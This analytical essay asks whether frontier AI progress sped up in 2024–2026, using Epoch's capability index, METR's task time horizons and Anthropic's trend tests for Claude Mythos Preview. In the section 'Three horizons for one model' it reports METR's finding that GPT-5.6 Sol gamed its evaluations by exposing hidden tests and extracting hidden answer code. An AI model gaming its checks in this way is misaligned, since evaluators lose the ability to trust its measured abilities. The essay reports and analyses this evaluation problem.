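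The clearest evidence for the jump comes from the months when developers released models both with and without extra training in reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released V3 in December 2024 and R1 less than four weeks later. R1 started from the same base model as V3 and received extra training in reasoning. R1's ECI score was 139.7 and V3's was 133.1, and their 90% intervals do not overlap. Epoch estimates that the extra training raised the total computing power used by less than a fifth. The gain was smaller for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which scored only one point more than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash released the month before.

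The change of slope is less certain. Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a reasoning model, so the two groups overlap for less than six months. Outside that overlap, comparing reasoning models with the rest means comparing a later period with an earlier one, so the steeper slope would also reflect anything else that changed around the end of 2024.

The old line also averages over uneven progress. In Epoch's table, the frontier rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the following year, the best non-reasoning model gained 11 points. The 6 points a year is the average of a flat year and a fast one, and GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points. If the fast year is the better guide, non-reasoning models had already sped up in 2024, and reasoning models added a jump and a modest further increase.

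This may explain why the earlier analysis's interval for the date of the bend ends on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before the first reasoning model came out. The fitting method could also explain it. The two fitted lines have to meet, so the fit cannot jump and instead bends early to reach the higher level in time. The two lines from the September update cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards. A jump in September could therefore show up as a bend in the spring.

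Epoch is cautious about the label. Over the same few months, developers began to use more computing power on each answer, train models to write out intermediate steps, and rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The benchmark data cannot separate the effects of these three changes. The reasoning split also has some advantage from hindsight in the forecasting test, because Epoch added that split to the list after people knew that reasoning models had mattered.

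### The measure that did not speed up

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Epoch offers two explanations, which have very different implications for how general the speed-up was.

One explanation is that developers had not trained for this kind of task. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a program can easily supply one when a maths problem has a right answer or code has to pass a test. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where scoring is easy and developers have explicitly aimed to improve. Progress on work that is harder to check may have been slower. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a related complaint about benchmarks in general, that mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks and leaves out the messier parts of real work.

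Automatic checking can't be the full explanation, though, because a program also scores WeirdML, by measuring how accurately the model's code classifies examples. According to Epoch, WeirdML differs from the other measures in its tight limits. It allows five attempts and no tools, so a model that has learned to run its code, read the error and try again many times gets little use out of that habit. The exception therefore suggests that the gains were concentrated in the conditions developers trained for. It provides little evidence about writing, management or other work that nobody can score automatically, since none of the four measures covers such work.

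The other explanation is a shortage of early data. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change in slope would be hard to detect.

*WeirdML Time Horizons*, a separate analysis by the benchmark's creator, converts the results into task lengths. It uses language models' guesses of how long a human researcher would need, because the author could not afford to time real people. Ten successive record-holders fit a single exponential with a doubling time of 4.8 months, but the individual figures contain something like the jump that Epoch found elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 1.9 hours in June 2024, and o1-preview, one of the first two reasoning models, reached 6.2 hours in September. That is an increase by a factor of 3.3, compared with the 1.5 expected from the trend over the same period.

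From o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon doubled about every six and a half months, slower than the five months or so between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But GPT-4's horizon could be anything from 4 to 51 minutes, which puts the earlier doubling time between two and a half and ten months. The later slope could therefore be much flatter than the earlier one or clearly steeper. On these figures, the lack of early data is enough to explain why WeirdML appears to be an exception, so the exception is weak evidence that there was no speed-up on WeirdML.

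### One new method or a loop?

The 2024 data support the claim that progress sped up, but they give little support to the claim that AI caused the speed-up by doing research. In METR's figures, which Epoch used, the best models of mid-2024 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person about 20 minutes. Such models could help a programmer with small jobs, but they could hardly have done enough research to double the pace of the field.

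A new training method is enough to explain the steeper trend. If each round of additional training on problems with checkable answers adds about the same number of points, the best score rises each year by the earlier annual gain plus the gain from the new method, until that method stops producing gains.

A feedback loop would keep raising the slope, but slowly at first. If a frontier would rise 14 points a year without the loop, and every 10 points of capability make research 10% faster, it would gain 15 points in the first year, 17.5 in the second and 21 in the third. The loop would add only one point in the first year, far too little to notice.

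The higher slope might also be temporary. Developers began with very little reinforcement learning, so they could multiply it without spending much more in total. They cannot keep doing this once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget. According to a note in Epoch's data, reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, used about 10% as much computing power as the initial training. A slide that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 three months later implied up to 100%. If this early growth was the main cause of the speed-up, progress at the frontier should have begun to slow within a year or so.

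The rate of improvement then stayed nearly constant. The best ECI score rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. We would expect this pattern if a single change in 2024 was followed by steady progress. For the reasons of scale described earlier, the constant rate doesn't rule out a loop, but it gives no sign of one that was getting stronger.

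### Why several curves still fit

Epoch could not settle on one rate of growth, because on each measure several of the other accelerating curves also forecast well. The test was good at rejecting constant progress. Because a single straight line also had to fit the slow early years, its forecasts were repeatedly too low once the frontier had sped up. Any curve that bent upwards avoided this error.

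A quadratic shows how similar the remaining candidates can look. It is fitted to the frontier values that Epoch's two lines give for March of each year from 2023 to 2026, and the table extends both the lines and the quadratic.

| March of | Two lines | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 123.0 | 122.5 |
| 2024 | 129.4 | 130.8 |
| 2025 | 144.4 | 142.9 |
| 2026 | 158.5 | 159.0 |
| 2027 | 172.7 | 178.9 |
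| 2028 | 186.9 | 202.7 |

A line that steepened once and a curve that keeps steepening never differ by more than 1.5 points over the first four dates. Six months after the last of those dates, they are less than 3 points apart, which is about the uncertainty in a single model's score. By March 2028 the gap is 16 points. It is therefore hard to tell them apart with a test that covers only the next six months, although they imply very different futures.

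### The frontier at the end of 2026

The latest scores are above the straight line. GPT-6 Astra, released in early September 2026, scores 169, compared with about 165 on the line for reasoning models at that date. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and that it scores 174. The line gives 168 for that date, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174 for the next record. The quadratic in the table gives 172.

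Fable 5.2 is thus at the very top of the expected range. If the old trend had continued, about one new record in twenty would land above the range. But there have been seven or eight records a year since reasoning models appeared, and if each had an independent chance, at least one would land above the range in about a third of years. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's contributions to research could be speeding up progress, and add that this score is "just one data point".

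Fable 5.2's position at the edge of the range also depends on how Epoch calculates the index. Its score of 174 comes from the Bayesian method that *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced that month, while the trend line comes from the older method. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, which is small compared with the 6 points between Fable 5.2 and the trend line but enough to put the model just inside or just outside the range.

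Perfect scores are a further complication because the logistic curve never reaches 100%. In the simple formula, a perfect score would imply infinite capability, so whoever fits the curve has to replace it with a slightly lower one. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, using 99.9% instead of 99% raises the implied capability by 11 ECI points. The effect on the whole index is smaller because it combines many benchmarks, but Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that it still matters. This uncertainty is greatest at the frontier because the strongest models get the most perfect scores. METR has a similar difficulty with its own tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

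Any speed-up in late 2026 would add to the one in 2024. METR's assessment of Anthropic, as Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it, compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, most of which already had the steeper slope.

The next year of records should show whether Fable 5.2 was a lucky result, a one-off jump or the start of faster progress. If it was a lucky result and the frontier returns to the old trend, the frontier will reach about 182 in November 2027. If it was a one-off jump and progress continues from there at 14 points a year, the frontier will reach 188. If the rate of progress doubled in June 2026, it will reach around 202.

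## METR's time horizons: a trend that outgrew its test

Unlike the ECI, METR's time horizon is measured in a familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By mid-2026, the best models could complete so many of METR's tasks that METR could no longer say how long their horizons were.

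### From human hours to one number

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

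The last step is to fit a logistic curve, like the one behind the ECI, to the results:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model completes a task that a human completes in time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply $p$ falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the probability is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is $h/4^{1/\beta}$.

These curves can be very shallow. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a 50% horizon of 14 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. That implies a $\beta$ of about 0.53. On tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, the model would succeed 41% of the time.

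A model's chance of success can be far from 50% on individual tasks at its 50% horizon. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also for people who are new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. Someone who already knows the code may need much less time.

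ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how much errors in the human times matter. Allowing for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, the trend line moves up but its slope stays the same. The slope would change if the error depended on task length, for example because METR gave harder tasks to better programmers. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

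### How fast do horizons double?

Each doubling has the same height on METR's chart, so a straight line shows exponential growth. The line bends upwards only if the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into $4/(1-0.9)=40$ months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. There is little sign of this in the first year, when the horizon grows about tenfold, compared with eightfold if every doubling takes four months. After two years, it has grown about 415-fold, compared with 64-fold.

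METR's estimates since GPT-4 are as follows:

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
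| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | 5 to 40 hours for the lowest figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | Not reported |

The estimates up to Claude Opus 4.5 date from January, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

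The doubling time in METR's January table depends heavily on the starting year. It is 197 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. At these rates, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, respectively.

The sequence could come from a single change of pace rather than a doubling time that keeps shrinking. If horizons doubled every eight months until the end of 2023 and every four months over the next two years, the average doubling time up to the end of 2025 would be 6.2 months measured from the start of 2019, 4.8 months from the start of 2023 and 4 months from the start of 2024.

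The 89-day figure is also based on very little data. Only eleven models in the January re-estimate set a record on release, some of those came out in 2023, and METR's table gives no uncertainty interval for the figure. The horizon doubled every 89 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, but every 137 days between o3, released seven weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-5.

The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's earlier suite of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new suite lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

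Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) replaced METR's assumption that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

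The frontier crossed most of that easy stretch in 2024, when progress on METR's chart was fastest. The horizon doubled about every 80 days from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From there to Claude Opus 4.5, a range entirely above the easy stretch, it doubled about every 113 days. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may therefore come from the scale. But the later doubling time is still much shorter than the old one of seven months, and the ECI also shows a speed-up in 2024. The data support a faster trend since 2024, but not a doubling time that keeps falling.

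### The top of the scale

To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the hardest tasks in the suite take humans about 30 hours. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

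Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and its interval of 5 to 66 hours covers nearly four doublings. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the original estimate of about 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20. The model's estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee thinks this increase did a lot to create the impression that progress was accelerating. The jump largely disappears at 80% reliability, where Todd found that Claude Opus 4.6 was on or slightly below the trend.

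The fitting procedure caused another problem. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to 12 hours and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 293. Too strong a penalty makes the curve too flat. If most tasks are shorter than the model's horizon, a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length, so the error is largest for the strongest models.

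An ordinary benchmark flattens when it saturates, but a time horizon has no maximum, so saturation can make it shoot upwards. The table shows what different success rates on 16-hour tasks would imply, using the shallow curve of Claude Opus 4.6:

| Success on 16-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 60% | 35 hours |
| 70% | 80 hours |
| 80% | 224 hours |
| 90% | About 1,050 hours |

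If METR had ten such tasks, each step in the table would correspond to one more solved task. Solving a few more tasks could therefore raise the horizon from two working days to half a working year. Any horizon longer than the longest task is extrapolated from the curve.

A take-off could produce the same numbers. If a model learned to plan and correct its mistakes well enough to handle work of any length, its success rate would stop falling as tasks got longer, $\beta$ would approach zero and the horizon would become infinite. But $\beta$ would also approach zero if the suite's longest tasks were too easy for the model and its few remaining failures came from badly written tasks of all lengths. Only testing the model on longer tasks could distinguish between these explanations.

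METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to find the time.

### Three horizons for one model

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended mainly on how METR scored cheating. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some runs the model submitted intermediate answers containing code that exposed the hidden tests. On another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

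METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but left several informative long tasks with no data, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, which is more than a year of progress even at one doubling every 89 days.

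More than one of these rules is defensible. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have found an honest solution if cheating had been impossible. METR considered none of the figures robust. It used other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. That is sensible for a risk assessment, but the result cannot be used to test for a break in the trend, because METR used the trend to interpret it.

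### The November update

METR published a new suite on 20 November 2026, in the update by Kinniment and colleagues. The suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

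These second-hand figures fit a steady exponential. The horizon rose from 3.6 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to a 40-hour week in September 2026, doubling about every 3.7 months. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different suites. Still, a doubling time of 3.6 months is no shorter than the one for 2025, so the new estimate is no evidence that the trend is accelerating.

Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

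Companies also track how their models do on real research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to the two success rates for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That implies a doubling time of about five months, though two points per date are too few for a precise figure.

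Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that convert capability-index scores into METR horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap is unsurprising, because an expert in the relevant field can be up to ten times faster than the people METR times. If the gap were a constant multiple, the doubling time would be unchanged. Naam's stronger objection is that the gap is growing, and the slower doubling in OpenAI's data is consistent with this.

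### A forecast of a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. An S-curve begins like an exponential, reaches its steepest point and then levels off. METR had fitted one to its own data and found that the steepest point lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to 15 record-holding models, the latest from November 2025, and found that this point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

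New results quickly exceeded this simple curve. Such an S-curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. In June 2025, the best models had horizons of about 100 minutes on the suite that Ge and colleagues used, which implies a limit of three to four hours. METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours in December, and it added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart eleven days after the date on the preprint.

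The paper's main model combines two S-curves:

$$h(d)=\gamma_1\,b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\,r(d)\big)$$

Here $d$ is a model's release date, $b$ is the capability of the base model and $r$ is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning training. The constant $\gamma_1$ sets the overall scale, and $\gamma_2$ sets the weight of reasoning. Because the base-model and reasoning parts multiply, fast growth in one can make up for a slowdown in the other. A series of S-curves can therefore look like one long exponential until the last of them levels off.

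In the fitted model, the base component is steepest in November 2024 and the reasoning component in June 2026. The model's forecast agrees with METR's until about 3 July 2026, after which METR's line keeps rising and the two-part curve begins to level off. Ge and colleagues present this as a plausible alternative rather than a firm prediction. Their model had a smaller average error than METR's exponential, but it has more parameters. They measured the errors in minutes, which gives the few longest horizons most of the weight, whereas METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons.

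By a rough calculation, the horizon should have levelled off at no more than about 13 hours. METR's trend, a doubling every seven months, reaches a little over six hours in July 2026 when extended from the last model in the paper's data. The reasoning component would then be about halfway to its limit, so its remaining growth could at most double the horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to 13 hours in February, and the horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, a work week, is three times as long. Unless that report is badly wrong, the horizon passed the predicted plateau within months.

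The general idea is harder to refute. Ge and colleagues say that progress will level off unless another breakthrough matches the effect of reasoning, so a defender can explain continued growth by adding a third component. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts more specifically that limits on scaling up reinforcement learning will slow progress in 2026 or 2027. The post estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months early in 2026, almost the same as the 3.6 months reported in November. But a trend fitted to several years of data would be slow to reflect a slowdown that had only just begun.

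### Must horizons eventually grow faster than exponentially?

Todd reports that many people expect the time horizon to eventually grow superexponentially. They argue that an AI system that can finish tasks lasting several weeks must have learned general skills of planning and correcting errors. The same skills should let it finish tasks lasting several months, so each doubling should be easier than the last.

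Simple arithmetic supports part of this. If a task is a chain of steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. If the model can also find and repair its mistakes, repairing 80% of them makes the horizon five times as long, repairing 90% makes it ten times as long, and repairing all of them removes the limit. Steady improvement in error correction would then make the horizon infinite at a finite date.

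A reader of Todd's essay replied with an analogy. A junior developer who learns to build a major feature over several weeks with little supervision does not automatically become as good as a senior developer at guiding a million-line project. Longer projects require different skills, such as deciding what to build and foreseeing which early choices will cause trouble years later, so a model could correct every mistake it recognised and still choose the wrong design.

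This reply is persuasive about real projects, and the poor results on METR's open-ended tasks support it. It is weaker as a prediction about METR's chart. Most of the chart's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check, so they leave out much of what separates a senior software developer from a junior one. The horizon on such tasks could grow faster than exponentially while models remained poor at running a large project. AI developers could also train models directly in the senior developer's skills, and the horizon might then keep growing even if those skills didn't transfer automatically from shorter tasks.

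Early readings have not settled the matter. After GPT-5's release, tdo (2025) gave its 80% horizon as 25 minutes in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*, compared with a previous record of 20. A commenter called this strong evidence against the fast take-off scenario AI 2027, whose superexponential curve reached four hours at the end of 2025. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026, only months behind that curve. Four hours is well within the range of METR's tasks, so the 80% horizon can still show a change of pace after the 50% horizon has become unreliable.

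## Claude Mythos Preview: one model above the line

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, scored well above the company's own trend on the AECI. The eight Claude models that had set company records up to Claude Opus 4.6 followed a line rising 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, announced only two months after Opus 4.6 came out, was about 5.8 points above that line, or five months ahead of trend. Anthropic gave the model to a small group of technology and cybersecurity companies and kept it from the public because of safety concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

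### The slope-ratio test

Anthropic introduced its test for acceleration in the system card for Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. The company computes the AECI from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. It then takes each Claude model's best score and keeps only the models that beat all earlier ones. It picks a breakpoint, fits one line to the scores before it and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that the pace has doubled.

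Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The forum analysis *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes for two of these breakpoints. The pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6.

The choice of breakpoint matters this much because so few models come after it. Only Mythos Preview comes after Opus 4.6, so the ratio depends on one score and one date. A simplified calculation shows how far one model can move the ratio. Suppose every earlier model lies exactly on the line of 13.6 points a year, Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it, and the later line starts from the old one at the breakpoint.

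| Change to the calculation | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the break at Opus 4.6 | 48 | 3.6 |
| Mythos Preview scores 4 points lower | 24 | 1.8 |
| Mythos Preview scores 4 points higher | 72 | 5.3 |
| Anthropic announces it two months later, with the same score | 24 | 1.8 |
| The break comes at Opus 4.5 | 26 | 1.9 |
| The fit also counts Claude Opus 4.7 | 32 | 2.3 |

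An error of four points is realistic. Anthropic later published a 95% interval for the successor model, Claude Mythos 5, that extended about four points either way. A shift of two months is also realistic, because a company can announce a model at different stages of its development. *Over Eight Months* suggests that Anthropic may have announced Mythos Preview unusually early because it did not have to prepare a public release, which would exaggerate the jump. But Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic probably evaluated the model after a longer delay than usual, which would hide part of the jump.

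The last row of the table shows the effect of counting only models that set a new record. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, but the test excludes it because it was weaker. Only the next record can lower the ratio, so evidence of a slowdown arrives later than evidence of a speed-up.

Anthropic's error bars come from refitting the index to 100 random subsets, each containing 80% of the benchmarks. They show how much the score depends on individual benchmarks, but not how it is affected by a bias across the whole collection, such as one towards coding. Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, and says that another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely. Anthropic also repeated the analysis with only the data available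 at each past release date, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it was the latest. This was a sensible check, because the detector that Ho and colleagues tested often raised false alarms even with data on far more models.

### Opus 4.7 on the old line

Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the same line, which put it less than a month ahead of trend. In the model's system card, Anthropic concluded that it was on the trend from before Mythos Preview and within the usual scatter. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* is consistent with this, giving the model a public score of 157, only a point more than Opus 4.6.

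This is weak evidence that Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research, although some readers drew that conclusion. Nine days is far too short for one model to help build the next, even if Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for some weeks before the announcement. Opus 4.7 is better evidence against the claim that everything Anthropic built had started to improve faster by April. If better research methods had caused the jump, they should have helped the smaller model too, unless Anthropic had not yet applied them to it.

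Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview was above trend because of its size. On this view, the gap between the two models is roughly what Anthropic gained by moving to a larger kind of model.

Claude Opus 4.8 is a slightly better test of whether Mythos Preview sped up later work, because it came out on 28 May, seven weeks after Mythos Preview was announced. It was also on trend. Anthropic scored it at 155.5 on a reduced set of 11 evaluations, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. But seven weeks is short compared with the time it takes to develop a model. The Opus models may also have depended on Mythos Preview in ways the scores don't measure. If Anthropic trained them partly on Mythos Preview's answers, they might have fallen below the trend line without that training.

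### Why the jump looks smaller on Epoch's scale

Other estimates put Mythos Preview close to trend, which seemed to contradict Anthropic. Epoch had not published a score for the model, and the estimate of about 161 on Epoch's scale came from Naam, who had converted Anthropic's own AECI values. Todd at first treated this as a disagreement between two indices and asked which one to trust, but a reader of his essay pointed out that both charts used the same data.

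Most of the difference comes from the line that each chart uses for comparison. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models, while Naam's chart compared it with models from all the leading developers, and Anthropic had been behind. The scores in Epoch AI's table are enough to draw both lines on one scale:

| Line fitted to Epoch's scores | Slope (points a year) | Value on 7 April 2026 | Height of a score of 161 above it |
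|---|---|---|---|
| Eight record-setting Claude models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 | 14.3 | 155.6 | 5.4 |
| Eleven records by any developer, o1-mini to GPT-5.4 Pro | 13.4 | 158.8 | 2.2 |

The same score is thus more than five points above Anthropic's trend but only about two above the industry's, so Mythos Preview was a much larger step for Anthropic than for the frontier as a whole. The first gap is close to Anthropic's figure of 5.8, so the two charts are consistent.

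The scale also contained a mistake. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name, in June and October 2024. Epoch sets the June version at 130, but *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that Anthropic at first gave that value to the October version. Anthropic corrected this in the system card for Opus 4.7. Todd reports that the mistake had made Anthropic's numbers too high and that Naam's conversion did not fully allow for it, so even 161 was probably a little too high.

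Giving a better model the value 130 would raise other scores if Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, as Epoch does. On Epoch's scale, the October version scores 134.3, which is 15.7 points below GPT-5. Stretching those 15.7 points to 20 makes every gap on the scale 27% larger, so models above 150 end up too high. Reversing the stretch moves Mythos Preview from 161 to 158.6 and Opus 4.6 from 153 to 152.4. *Over Eight Months* estimates 159 and 152 from Anthropic's corrected chart, which fits this explanation well. The mistake does not affect the slope ratio, since it stretches both slopes equally.

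The choice of benchmarks might explain some of what remains. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's index. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely because agentic coding matters more for starting a feedback loop.

Mythos Preview's gains were uneven. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and called the model a major advance in developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. In one of Anthropic's tests, which asked models to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits, Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of attempts, Opus 4.8 in 8.8% and Opus 4.7 in 1.2%. On CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source software, their scores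 were much closer, at 83.1%, 78.8% and 73.1% respectively. An index would therefore show a much larger jump for Mythos Preview if it had many exploit-writing tasks than if it had many tasks like CyberGym's, where the gain was ordinary.

Even so, the choice of benchmarks can't account for most of the jump. Epoch did test Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, which came out in June. It scored 162.5, which is 4.4 points above the extended line for Claude models, while Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are almost exactly on that line. Epoch's scores therefore show a similar gap between the two kinds of model without using Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

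### Todd's four explanations

Todd considered four possible causes. Mythos Preview might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have caught up with its rivals. Its training run might have been unusually large. The model might have learned general agentic skills that make each further improvement easier. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they could make progress three times as fast. These causes predict different things about later models:

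| Cause | Next large Claude models | Next Opus models | Time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Return to the old line | Stay on the old line | Stay on trend |
| Catching up | Rise at the industry's pace | Rise at about the old pace | Stay on trend for the industry |
| Unusually large training run | Stay about as far above the old line | Stay on the old line unless they grow too | Step up once |
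| General agentic skills | Pull further ahead, mainly on agentic tasks | Speed up once they learn the skills | Double faster and faster |
| Faster researchers | Pull further ahead on most tasks | Speed up too, after a delay | Double faster |

Todd thought the most plausible explanations were chance, catching up and a large training run, without ruling out the others. Catching up is the easiest to check, and Epoch's scores support it. When it came out, Opus 4.5 was about four points below the industry's line. Opus 4.6 was less than two points below it, and Mythos Preview was at or slightly above it. But catching up doesn't explain how Anthropic closed the gap so quickly, so any of the other explanations could also be true.

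The evidence for a large training run is indirect. Todd notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. A company that trains such a model early gets some future progress sooner, but it can't keep increasing the size of its training runs at that rate. However, *Over Eight Months* cites a guess by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that training took about $10^{27}$ computing operations, which is roughly where Epoch's long-term trend for the largest training runs would put it. The run might still have been unusually large for Anthropic, but no reliable estimates for the company's recent models were available to check this.

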